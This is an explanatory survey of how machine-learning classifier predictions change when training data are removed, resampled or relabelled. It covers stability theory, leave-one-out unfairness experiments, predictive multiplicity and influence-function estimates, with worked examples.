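# Stability of classifier predictions under changes in training data, and what it means for interpretability

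## What does it mean for a prediction to be stable?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It may mark an email as spam, a loan applicant as likely to repay, or a photograph of a garment as a coat. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from examples whose categories are already known. A prediction is stable to the degree that it stays the same when those examples change slightly. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (Black and Fredrikson, 2021) describes an unstable prediction in which a person in reasonable financial health applies for a car loan, and the bank's model approves or rejects her depending on whether one unrelated person had once applied to the same bank. Statisticians have studied stability since the 1970s, at first to estimate how often a classifier errs on new cases. Later researchers treated it as a condition for interpreting a model or trusting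 its output.

### From examples to a label

The training set is a list of $n$ examples, each consisting of an input's features, which describe it, and its label, which is the correct category. Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing images, has 60,000 training examples. The features are the brightness values of a 28-by-28 grid of pixels, and the label is one of ten garment types. The learning algorithm takes the training set and produces a model. Stability is a property of the algorithm more than of any one model, because it concerns how much the model would change if the training data changed slightly.

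Most classifiers reach a label in two steps, which *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) treats separately. First, the model gives every possible label a predicted probability, its estimate of how likely that label is for the input. These probabilities sum to 1. A picture might get 0.7 for coat, 0.2 for pullover and 0.1 spread over the rest. The second step turns these probabilities into an answer. The usual rule, argmax, returns only the label with the highest probability, here "coat". Someone who sees only that label can't tell whether coat won with a probability of 0.7 or 0.34.

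A leave-one-out model is trained by running the same algorithm again with one example deleted from the training set. A training set of $n$ examples yields $n$ such models, one for each deletion. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the original model outputs for an input $x$, and let $\hat p^{\setminus i}(x)$ be the list from the model trained without example $i$.

The two models may differ in their average error over many inputs, their predicted probabilities for one input, and the label they return for that input. One of these can change a lot while another barely changes, even in the simplest classifier, one-nearest-neighbor, which copies the label of the training example closest to the input. Deleting example $i$ can affect only the inputs that had $i$ as their closest example. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) calculate in *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression*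 that, averaged over training sets, those inputs make up $1/n$ of the population, so with 10,000 examples the average error changes by at most one part in 10,000. However, the label returned for any one of those inputs may change.

### Why error came first

Much of stability theory is about error because stability analysis was originally used to estimate it. A model's error on its own training examples usually underestimates its true error, since the algorithm chose the model to fit those examples. One alternative is to delete each example in turn, predict its label from the others, and count the mistakes. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that for any rule that uses only the $k$ nearest examples, the mean squared gap between this estimate and the true error is at most $A/n$, where $n$ is the number of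 training examples and the constant $A$ depends only on $k$ and the number of labels. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) gives the intuition that if dropping an example barely changes the learned function, the function cannot be overfitting that example, so its training error is a fair guide to its error on new examples.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, made this into a general tool. Let the loss $\ell(A_S, z)$ be the penalty for the prediction that algorithm $A$, trained on the set $S$, makes on a case $z$ with a known label. The algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every training set $S$ and every example $i$ in it,

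$$\sup_z \left|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)\right| \le \beta .$$

In words, no single deletion changes the loss on any case by more than $\beta$. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}} .$$

"Error" here means average loss. With 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, $\beta = 1/n$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 0.06, with 95% confidence. The bound is useful only if $\beta$ shrinks about as fast as $1/n$. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that it does for a large family of methods that penalize complicated solutions, including support vector machines. A heavier penalty makes $\beta$ smaller.

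Uniform stability bounds the change in loss, so what it implies about labels depends on the loss. The natural choice for a classifier is 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The loss on a case can then only stay the same or change by 1, so $\beta$ must be 0 or 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that $\beta = 0$ means the algorithm returns the same function whatever the data, and $\beta = 1$ makes the bound useless. They avoided this problem by studying the real-valued score behind the label, so the best-known theory of stable classifiers is about the stability of scores.

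In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) consider a condition under which deleting training data rarely changes the label of a randomly chosen input. They regard this condition as stronger than they need, because to estimate error they only need the error to stay about the same. A person who receives one of the labels, however, has an interest in whether that particular label changes.

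### Stable probabilities, unstable labels

Tail stability is a condition on the probabilities themselves. In the form that Soloff and colleagues use, an algorithm has tail stability $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every training set of size $n$ and every input $x$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left\{\left\|\hat p(x) - \hat p^{\setminus i}(x)\right\| \ge \varepsilon\right\} \le \delta .$$

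The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. The formula holds when at most a fraction $\delta$ of all deletions move the probabilities by $\varepsilon$ or more.

This condition is more demanding than one on average error because it must hold at every input, but more lenient than uniform stability because it allows a few examples to have large effects. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, call the lenient kind average-case stability and the strict kind, which covers even the most influential example, worst-case stability. Some useful methods cannot have worst-case stability. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, cite a proof that this is true of every algorithm constrained to sparse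 solutions (ones that use few features). They also point out that an algorithm that ignores its data and always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless, so stability alone cannot be the goal.

It would be natural to expect that stable probabilities give a stable label. They need not. Suppose there are two labels, "approve" and "reject", and the full model gives an applicant the probabilities (0.501, 0.499). Argmax returns "approve". After one deletion the probabilities are (0.499, 0.501), and argmax returns "reject". The distance between the two lists is

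$$\sqrt{0.002^2 + 0.002^2} \approx 0.0028 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, tail stability counts this as no change. Suppose all $n$ leave-one-out models give (0.499, 0.501). The sum in the formula is still zero, so the condition holds for this applicant with $\delta = 0$, the best possible value, even though every deletion reverses her answer. A smaller $\varepsilon$ does not help, because one can always start from a closer tie. For example, the distance from (0.5001, 0.4999) to its mirror image is less than 0.0003. Soloff and colleagues attribute the problem to argmax, which is discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in its input can produce a completely different output.

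The same change in a prediction can look large or small depending on the loss used to measure it. If "approve" was correct, the 0–1 loss rises from 0 to 1, but cross-entropy loss, a common training objective equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, rises only from 0.691 to 0.695.

A second label can overtake the first only if the probabilities move by at least the gap between the two labels' probabilities divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so a change smaller than 0.01 cannot flip any label that leads by 0.0142 or more. If an algorithm's probabilities are stable, its labels can flip only in a thin band around the decision boundary, where the top two labels nearly tie. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, also locate the problem there, and distinguish output stability (of the probabilities)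 from selection stability (of the returned labels). Neither kind of stability implies the other. For example, a shift from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.55, 0.45) doesn't change the label, but it moves the probabilities by 0.57, and anyone reading them has lost most of the reason for confidence.

### What an average can hide

Error conceals instability for a different reason, and near-ties have nothing to do with it. A common measure, leave-one-out stability, deletes an example, looks at how the loss changes on *that same example*, and averages over all deletions. Black and Fredrikson built a three-point problem in which this measure is exactly zero and yet no prediction is safe. Points $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to class 0, and $x_3$ belongs to class 1. The learning rule is simply a list that specifies which classifier to return for each training set. The following labels fit their description:

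| Training set | Label for $x_1$ | Label for $x_2$ | Label for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three points | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Without $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Without $x_2$ | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Without $x_3$ | 0 | **1** | 1 |

When a point is deleted from the training data, the classifier still labels it correctly, so the loss on it doesn't change. But deleting $x_3$ flips the prediction on $x_2$, deleting $x_2$ flips the one on $x_1$, and deleting $x_1$ flips the one on $x_3$. The prediction on every point therefore depends on another training point, but the measure includes only the loss on the deleted point.

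In this table, checking overall error would reveal some change, since each deletion adds a mistake. But overall error can stay the same even when every prediction changes. For example, the majority algorithm, which Nachum and colleagues use as a test case, ignores the features and gives everyone whichever label is more common in the training set. Suppose the population is half A and half B, the training set has 501 As and 500 Bs, and ties go to B. The model labels everyone A and is wrong half the time. If any one of the 501 As is deleted, the new model labels everyone B and is also wrong half the time. About half of all possible deletions therefore reverse every prediction in the population without changing the error rate, because the new errors on the As cancel the corrected errors on the Bs.

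### Which change, exactly?

"Stable" is an incomplete description until someone says what changes. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, build this into their definition. For an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ whose output is a number between 0 and 1, they take a random pair consisting of the original data $Z$ and an altered version $Z'$, with a distribution $P$ that describes the alteration, and measure

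$$\beta_P^2(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim P}\left[(\mathcal{A}(Z) - \mathcal{A}(Z'))^2\right].$$

What the formula measures depends on $P$, the random change made to the training data. If $P$ deletes one random example, the formula gives the average squared leave-one-out change in the prediction. If $P$ instead corrupts a random subset of the data, the formula gives the average squared change caused by that corruption.

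Deleting one example is the mildest alteration in common use. Replacing one is slightly stronger because it combines a deletion and an addition, so under uniform stability $\beta$ the loss can change by up to $2\beta$. Cross-validation estimates error by holding out one block of data at a time, which deletes a fifth of the examples if there are five blocks. Bootstrap resampling, which bagging uses to train the models it averages, draws $n$ examples from the training set with replacement, so some can appear several times. Each example has a chance of $(1-1/n)^n$, about 37% for large $n$, of being absent. A resample of a 10,000-example training set therefore omits about 3,700 examples, while a leave-one-out test omits one, and a classifier can easily be stable under leave-one-out but unstable under resampling.

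A stability test should change the training data by an amount that suits the classifier's use. Edelhertz and colleagues work with verbal autopsy, in which a model assigns a cause of death from an interview with the dead person's relatives or caregivers. The training data change as diseases emerge and decline, and models trained in one region are used in others. Removing a single interview is a smaller change than either of these.

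Neural networks start training from random parameters and see the examples in random order, and the random seed determines both. Two runs on identical data with different seeds may disagree about an input, so attributing a changed label to a missing example requires keeping the seed fixed. The definition in the 2024 paper by Soloff and colleagues uses the same seed for the full and reduced training sets. Black and Fredrikson controlled for randomness in their experiments by fixing the seeds and initial parameters and turning off the graphics processor operations that vary from run to run. Another convention averages over seeds. The version of uniform stability for randomized algorithms in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) compares the expected loss before and after a deletion. An algorithm could easily meet that condition while its individual runs contradict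 one another, as long as the deletion doesn't change the average loss.

Finally, one can change the input, say by altering a few pixels, while keeping the training data and model fixed. Resistance to such changes is usually called robustness and is easily confused with stability. Black and Fredrikson compared two methods that make models more robust. Randomized smoothing, which combines predictions over noisy copies of the input, tended not to affect sensitivity to the deletion of a single training point. Adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to fool it, increased that sensitivity, with up to five times as many points changing their label.

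## How often does removing one training example change a prediction?

Black and Fredrikson made the most direct measurement in 2021. They trained neural networks, deleted one training example, trained again from the same random seed, and counted the predictions that differed. A single deletion changed about 2% of predictions on census data and 12% on a face-matching task. Later figures are hard to compare with these because most come from changing the seed, the labels or the choice of model.

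### Leave-one-out unfairness

Black and Fredrikson's measure, leave-one-out unfairness, describes one person's exposure under one training set. For an input $x$, a learning algorithm $h$ and a training set $S$,

$$\mathrm{LUF}(h,S,x) = \max_{i,k}\left|\Pr[h_S(x)=k] - \Pr[h_{S^{\setminus i}}(x)=k]\right| .$$

Here $h_S$ is the model trained on $S$, $k$ runs over the labels, $i$ runs over the training examples, and the probabilities are over the algorithm's random choices. The formula measures how arbitrary a prediction is and doesn't use the correct label, so a model that makes the same wrong prediction whichever example is removed scores zero. Because the formula takes a maximum, one influential example is enough to give a high score.

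Black and Fredrikson fixed the seeds in their experiments, so every probability, and therefore every score, is 0 or 1. The average score over all inputs is then the share of inputs whose prediction can change when a single training example is removed. Retraining once for every example would have taken too much computation, so for each dataset they trained one baseline network and 100 more (50 for the face data), each missing a different randomly chosen example.

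One of the networks predicted from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree, it predicted that she did, with confidence 0.87. The network trained without the record of one 39-year-old man, who had left school after 11th grade and worked in the service industry, predicted that she did not. Removing his record changed 603 predictions in all, about 2% of the dataset.

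The face-matching network decided whether two photographs showed the same person. With one particular individual in its training data, it matched two people who look nothing alike, with confidence 0.84. Without that individual, its confidence in the match was 0.07. By the previous section's measure, the predicted probabilities moved a distance of 1.09 out of a possible 1.41. Across training sets that differed in one image, 12% of predictions changed, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. With only two possible answers, each changed prediction went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Since accuracy changed by less than two points, between 5% and 7% of all pairs must have changed in each direction.

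### Any deletion or one deletion?

Their headline figures for the five datasets are larger, because they pool all the sampled deletions:

| Dataset | Task | Test accuracy | Gap between training and test accuracy | Inputs flipped by at least one sampled deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Creditworthiness from financial data | 75% | 25 points | 7% |
| Adult | Income from census data | 84% | 3 points | 10% |
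| Seizure | Seizures from brain recordings | 97% | 3 points | about 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Type of garment | 91% | 2 points | 6% to 8% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Whether two photographs match | 87% | 6 points | 77% |

The last column gives the share of inputs whose prediction flipped in at least one of the 100 deletions (50 for faces). This share is at least as large as the share flipped by any single deletion, and trying more deletions can't lower it. On Adult, the deletion described above flipped 2% of predictions, and 10% flipped in at least one of the 100 deletions. If each deletion had flipped an independent random 2%, about 87% would have flipped at least once. So either that deletion flipped unusually many predictions, or the deletions repeatedly flipped the same fragile ones.

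The column is also a lower bound, because testing more deletions could only add to the total. On Fashion-MNIST, the sample covered 100 of 60,000 possible deletions. Black and Fredrikson found that every deletion they tried, on every dataset, changed the prediction for at least one other input.

The column counts an input the same whether 1 or 60 of 100 single deletions change its prediction, so it doesn't show how likely a particular person's prediction is to change. The instability of an input, meaning the fraction of single deletions that change its prediction, distinguishes these cases. Soloff and colleagues measured it on Fashion-MNIST.

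### What predicts a high rate?

In Black and Fredrikson's experiments, test accuracy, the gap between training and test accuracy, and training set size did not reliably predict how often removing one training example changed a prediction. The face network was more accurate than the networks for German Credit and Adult, but its predictions flipped far more often. German Credit had by far the largest gap between training and test accuracy, which is the quantity classical stability theory is about, but fewer flips than Adult. Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training examples, and German Credit, with 800, had flip rates within a percentage point of each other, although one would expect a single example to matter less in the larger set. The experiments covered five datasets with several different network designs, and Black and Fredrikson say that they did not control for accuracy or for the gap, so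 the results don't show that these measures have no effect on the flip rate.

Adversarial training shows the largest mismatch between the gap and the share of flipped inputs. On Adult, it reduced the gap to essentially zero but raised the share from 10% to about 25%. It roughly doubled the share on most datasets and nearly tripled it on German Credit. One of the two methods tested made no difference on Seizure. Randomized smoothing usually changed the share by less than one percentage point. Black and Fredrikson tentatively suggest that adversarial training raises the share because it penalizes any change of label within some radius of each training example, so each example affects a larger stretch of the decision boundary. Smoothing acts only on a finished network, so it doesn't undo large shifts in the boundary.

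Network design affected the share, but not in a pattern that a developer could use. A deeper network raised it by nearly 10 points on Adult, while a shallower one lowered it on German Credit and raised it on Seizure. None of the designs or seeds tested eliminated the problem.

The most worrying finding is that, on most of the datasets, a substantial portion of the inputs whose predictions flipped had a baseline confidence above 0.9. If the probabilities had been stable, predictions could have flipped only when the top classes were nearly tied. The confident flips therefore mean that the probabilities were unstable, and changing the argmax rule alone would not fix that.

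Black and Fredrikson ran the same experiment with linear models and found substantially fewer flips on every dataset except the faces, where the linear model was unsuited to the task and only 58% accurate. Outside Fashion-MNIST, the linear models' confidence on flipped inputs was always within 10 points of 50%. So the flips depend on the model, not just the data. On Adult, the network was less stable than the linear model but about as accurate (84% each). On Seizure, the network was 16 points more accurate.

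### Is it the missing person, or any disturbance at all?

Fixing the seed guarantees that the deletion caused the flip, but not that anything about the deleted person mattered. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect shrinks quickly the later the disturbance comes. The paper compared the networks' parameters and internal activations, not their predicted labels. A deletion is present from the start of training and usually also changes how the remaining examples fall into batches. Some of the flips may therefore have happened just because something changed, and removing a different person might have caused them too.

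The definition of leave-one-out unfairness can separate the two cases if we apply it without fixing the seed. Suppose an applicant is approved under 60% of seeds, with or without example $i$ in the training data. Example $i$ then contributes nothing to her score. But if deleting it changes training enough to make the outcomes with and without it independent, the deletion flips her result under 48% of seeds. Someone who ran the experiment with a fixed seed would often conclude that her result depended on person $i$, when it depended on the seed.

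Black and Fredrikson compared the effect of deleting training examples with the effect of changing the random seed. They trained each network with 100 different seeds and counted flipped predictions the same way as before. Changing the seed flipped more predictions than deleting examples did on German Credit and Fashion-MNIST, and fewer on Adult and Seizure. The similar sizes of the two effects are consistent with the suspicion that they are partly the same effect, but don't prove it.

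Differential privacy is a guarantee, usually achieved by adding noise, that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output of an algorithm. Black and Fredrikson proved that it caps leave-one-out unfairness at about 0.105 when the privacy parameter is 0.1 and the chance of the guarantee failing is negligible. This cap applies to probabilities over the algorithm's random choices, so the noise may still decide the applicant's label in any one training run.

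Using a model whose result doesn't depend on a random seed avoids this ambiguity. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This model has a single best solution for each training set, so any change in a prediction comes from the data alone. They classified short texts using either word counts or features from BERT, a 2018 language model, and searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction, rather than deleting examples at random. In one case, the model had wrongly classified a film review as negative, and removing a single negative training review that also mentioned sex and drugs flipped the prediction.

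Such cases were not typical. With word counts as input, the sets their method found for film reviews contained 151 examples on average, though a few dozen were enough for many reviews. The method found a set whose removal flipped the prediction after retraining for 91% of tweets and 78% of film reviews, but only 11% of student essays. The search can miss smaller sets, so these numbers somewhat understate how easily predictions flip. Yang and colleagues also found that removing a small set could overturn some confident predictions, a milder version of what happened in the neural networks.

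### Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a small set of labeled examples. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers that share this starting point make similar predictions. They wrote table rows as sentences and fine-tuned 40 copies of T0, a language model from 2021, on each of six datasets, with 64, 128 or 512 examples. Only the random seed differed between copies. They compared models whose accuracy was within two points of a reference model's.

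At least two of the 40 models disagreed on the label for between 6% and 29% of inputs. As with the pooled deletions, this share grows with the number of models. The average pair of models disagreed on between 2% and 11% of inputs. Using more examples did not reliably reduce disagreement. Going from 64 to 512 examples cut the share of inputs with conflicting labels from 19% to 8% on a dataset about cars but raised it from 6% to 18% on one about heart disease.

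Confidence was again a poor guide to whether models would agree. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial two-dimensional data so that they could plot the decision boundaries. They found small patches of the wrong label in regions where a model should have been sure, and the patches were in different places for each seed. They proposed scoring a prediction by querying a single model at 30 points close to the input. The score is the predicted label's average probability at those points, minus the average absolute difference between those probabilities and the label's probability at the input. On the car data with 128 examples, this score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the disagreement between pairs of models, compared with 0.26 for confidence alone. On a set of about 100,000 hospital records, 20% of predictions had a confidence of at least 0.75 but a score below 0.75.

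These experiments vary the seed but keep the training data fixed, so they don't measure how often removing an example changes a prediction. They do show how much variation to expect in a fine-tuned language model when no examples are removed, which is a useful baseline for measuring that rate.

### Redrawing the labels

Deleting a training example shows how a prediction would change if one person were missing from the data. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) instead examines how predictions would change if the data included the same people but their outcomes had differed by chance. For example, a borrower with a 10% chance of falling behind on payments is recorded as a yes or no, though the outcome could have gone the other way. The "regret" of an input is the variance of its predicted probability across such redraws of all the training labels.

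Nobody can rerun history, so they simulate it. They fit a model, treat its probabilities as the truth, draw new labels from them, refit, and repeat. For logistic regression they also derived an approximate formula. In the simplest case, a group of $m$ people with identical features and probability $p$, who share no features with anyone else, has regret

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m} .$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the predictions is 5 percentage points for a group of 100 and 0.5 points for a group of 10,000. Predictions are more arbitrary for people in small groups and for people whose outcome was about equally likely to go either way.

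George and colleagues then took 13 million American home loans from 2020 to 2024, trained a model made of many decision trees on three quarters of them, and predicted which borrowers would at some point be 30 days late. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. This effect is small, even though redrawing every label changes the training data far more than deleting one example does. The remaining loans formed a long tail, with a maximum regret of 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to be in the tail.

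Because regret is measured in probabilities, someone right at the lender's cutoff can have a tiny regret and still get a different decision. The simulation is also only as good as the first model. On a telemarketing dataset where the true probabilities were known, it usually underestimated regret for the customers whose regret was highest.

### When the choice of model varies too

Models that are about equally accurate can still make different predictions for the same individual, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's loss. Predictive multiplicity differs from instability under changes in training data, because a prediction can change when the developer picks another good model even if the data stay fixed.

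*Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) uses "neighbouring datasets", which have the same size and differ in a few examples, to connect changes in training data with disagreement between models. Developers often choose between such datasets, for instance when they decide how to fill in missing values. The team trained 100 models on each version of the data, kept those that met a fixed standard of loss, and measured the share of test cases on which at least two of them disagreed. In US census income data, this share was 14% with one way of filling in missing values and 24% with another. The share measures disagreement among models trained on the same dataset, so it doesn't measure how many predictions would change if one kept the model and switched the dataset.

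Ganesh and colleagues' theorem concerns replacing a single example rather than deleting it. Suppose that the example in one dataset is at least as hard for every good model as its replacement in the other, and that the best possible models agree. Then the dataset with the harder example has classes that overlap at least as much, and its set of good models is contained in the other's, so its multiplicity is the same or lower. Earlier work had linked noisy, overlapping classes with *more* multiplicity, but it compared separate tasks and adjusted the standard for a good model to each. Ganesh and colleagues keep the standard fixed, so harder data push some models below it. For changes to many examples, they offer only a conjecture. In experiments on choosing which examples to label next, the rank correlation between overlap and multiplicity ranged from −0.44 to −0.84 for logistic regression but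 was weaker for random forests, between −0.01 and −0.41.

How bad can disagreement between good models get? Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, worked out the worst case. If $r$ out of $K$ models misclassify a person, and there are only two labels, then $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. If the models have an average error rate $\bar L$, and $f$ is the fractional part of $\mu = K\bar L$, then

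$$\text{average pairwise agreement} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - f(1-f)}{K(K-1)/2} .$$

For two models that are each right 60% of the time, the formula gives a minimum agreement of 20%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) uses these numbers to illustrate how two seeds could produce language models with the same accuracy but very different predictions. Its example is therefore the most extreme case possible with two labels at that accuracy.

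Singh and Castillo found much more agreement than the worst case in their study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. From the tool's records, they built 78 simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups, then compared their predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of people. The formula gives a minimum of about 54% for 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, which is roughly the rules' error rate before the adjustment for group differences. All 78 rules agreed on nearly 70% of people, even though the weights they gave to individual features varied a good deal.

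Other studies of model choice have been less reassuring. In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) found that conflicting predictions were easy to find among high-performing published classifiers for two credit datasets and Adult. They expect the problem to grow as models become more flexible. Singh and Castillo think their own result may be partly due to their extra requirements, such as never letting signs of rehabilitation raise a score, because these leave fewer admissible models. Their rules are also linear, and the disagreements clustered among people whose scores were close to the threshold, much like the flips in Black and Fredrikson's linear models.

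## Which training examples does a prediction depend on?

Counting flips shows that some predictions depend on individual training examples, but not which examples. The direct way to find out is to train every leave-one-out model. An example's influence on a prediction is how much the prediction changes when that example is left out of training. Statisticians have long used such deletions to check linear regressions, and the method is still practical for small models. In the textbook chapter *Influential Instances*, a model predicts a penguin's sex from body measurements, and finding the influence of all 222 training examples takes 222 retrainings. With 1,000 examples and a model that takes a day to train, the retraining would take almost three years.

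Training-data attribution methods trace a model's output back to its training examples, usually without repeated retraining. Many build on influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

### Estimating a deletion without retraining

An influence function treats deletion as the end of a gradual change. Give one example, $z_i$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in training, so that the parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimize

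$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(z_j,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_i,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting the example. We can estimate the solution at $-1/n$ without retraining by calculating how fast the solution changes with $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ and extrapolating.

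At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_j,\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

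Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the estimated change in the parameters, and the chain rule turns that into a change in the probability $\hat p(x)$ of a given label:

$$\hat p^{\setminus i}(x) - \hat p(x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\, \hat p(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

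The first factor measures how sensitive this prediction is to the parameters. The inverse Hessian makes the parameter change larger in directions that the training data constrain weakly. The last factor is the slope of the deleted example's loss, which is close to zero if the model fits that example well.

For a model with millions of parameters, $H$ is too large to invert directly, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test case's gradient. They do this once per test case, and each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

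The derivation assumes that the loss can be differentiated twice and is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), and that training has reached that minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and picked an image it misclassified. They then took the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence on that image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss.

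### A worked example

The extrapolation can still be badly wrong for the most influential examples. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 1.5). The first three points lie exactly on a line of slope 1. The fourth is farther from the origin and well below that line, so it lowers the fitted slope to $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 15/25 = 0.6$.

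Write $r_i = y_i - \hat\theta x_i$ for the gap between a point and the fitted line. Deleting point $i$ changes the slope by

$$\underbrace{\frac{-x_i r_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}}_{\text{influence function}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{-x_i r_i}{\sum_j x_j^2 - x_i^2}}_{\text{exact}} .$$

| Deleted point | Leverage, $x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$ | Estimated new slope | Exact new slope |
|---|---|---|---|
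| (1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| (4, 1.5) | 0.64 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The estimate is nearly exact for the first point but only 36% of the true effect for the high-leverage one, because it uses the Hessian of the full data. The high-leverage point supplies 16 of the 25 units of curvature, so removing it leaves only 9, and the slope changes much more than estimated.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted score is above 2.5, and an applicant has $x = 3$. The full model gives her 1.8, so she is rejected. The influence function predicts that without the fourth point she would get 2.23 and still be rejected, but retraining gives 3.0, so she would be approved. In least squares, dividing the estimated change by one minus the removed point's leverage gives the exact change. Most models have no such simple correction, and *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) notes that influence functions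 remain inaccurate for extreme influence.

### What fails in deep networks

A neural network's loss has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them, so the Hessian may have no inverse. The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that never has negative curvature and add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, which is called damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this modified formula on language models.

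The repair makes the formula computable but doesn't guarantee that its estimates are accurate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small, shallow networks and often erroneous in very deep and wide ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They deleted random examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits, retrained five kinds of network from scratch, and compared the actual change in test loss with the estimate. The rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, so the estimates were almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

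The same estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with something else, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(\theta,x_j),\, f(\theta^s,x_j)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,L(z_i,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped, $f$ is the network's output, and $D_j$ measures how far the output for example $j$ has moved. In words, it raises the loss on the deleted example while keeping the other outputs and the parameters close to where they were. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question from the one people usually have in mind.

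Answering that different question is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples, but it doesn't show whether a prediction is stable. The car-loan applicant wants to know what the bank would have decided if the other person had never applied, and a network retrained from scratch without that person's data may end up at a different minimum. An estimate that starts from the existing network and stays close to it can't account for that.

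### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Many predictions stay the same when any one training example is deleted but change when a group is deleted. Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest group that would flip a given prediction, using influence functions to avoid trying every combination. Their simpler algorithm estimates how much each deletion would move the predicted probability, sorts the examples by that estimate, and adds them to the set until their total estimated effect would push the probability across the decision threshold. A second algorithm then updates the parameters as if that set were gone, estimates the influences again, and looks for a smaller set inside the first. It needed only 2.3 passes on average. The 151-example average for film reviews came from this second algorithm, while the simpler one averaged 247.

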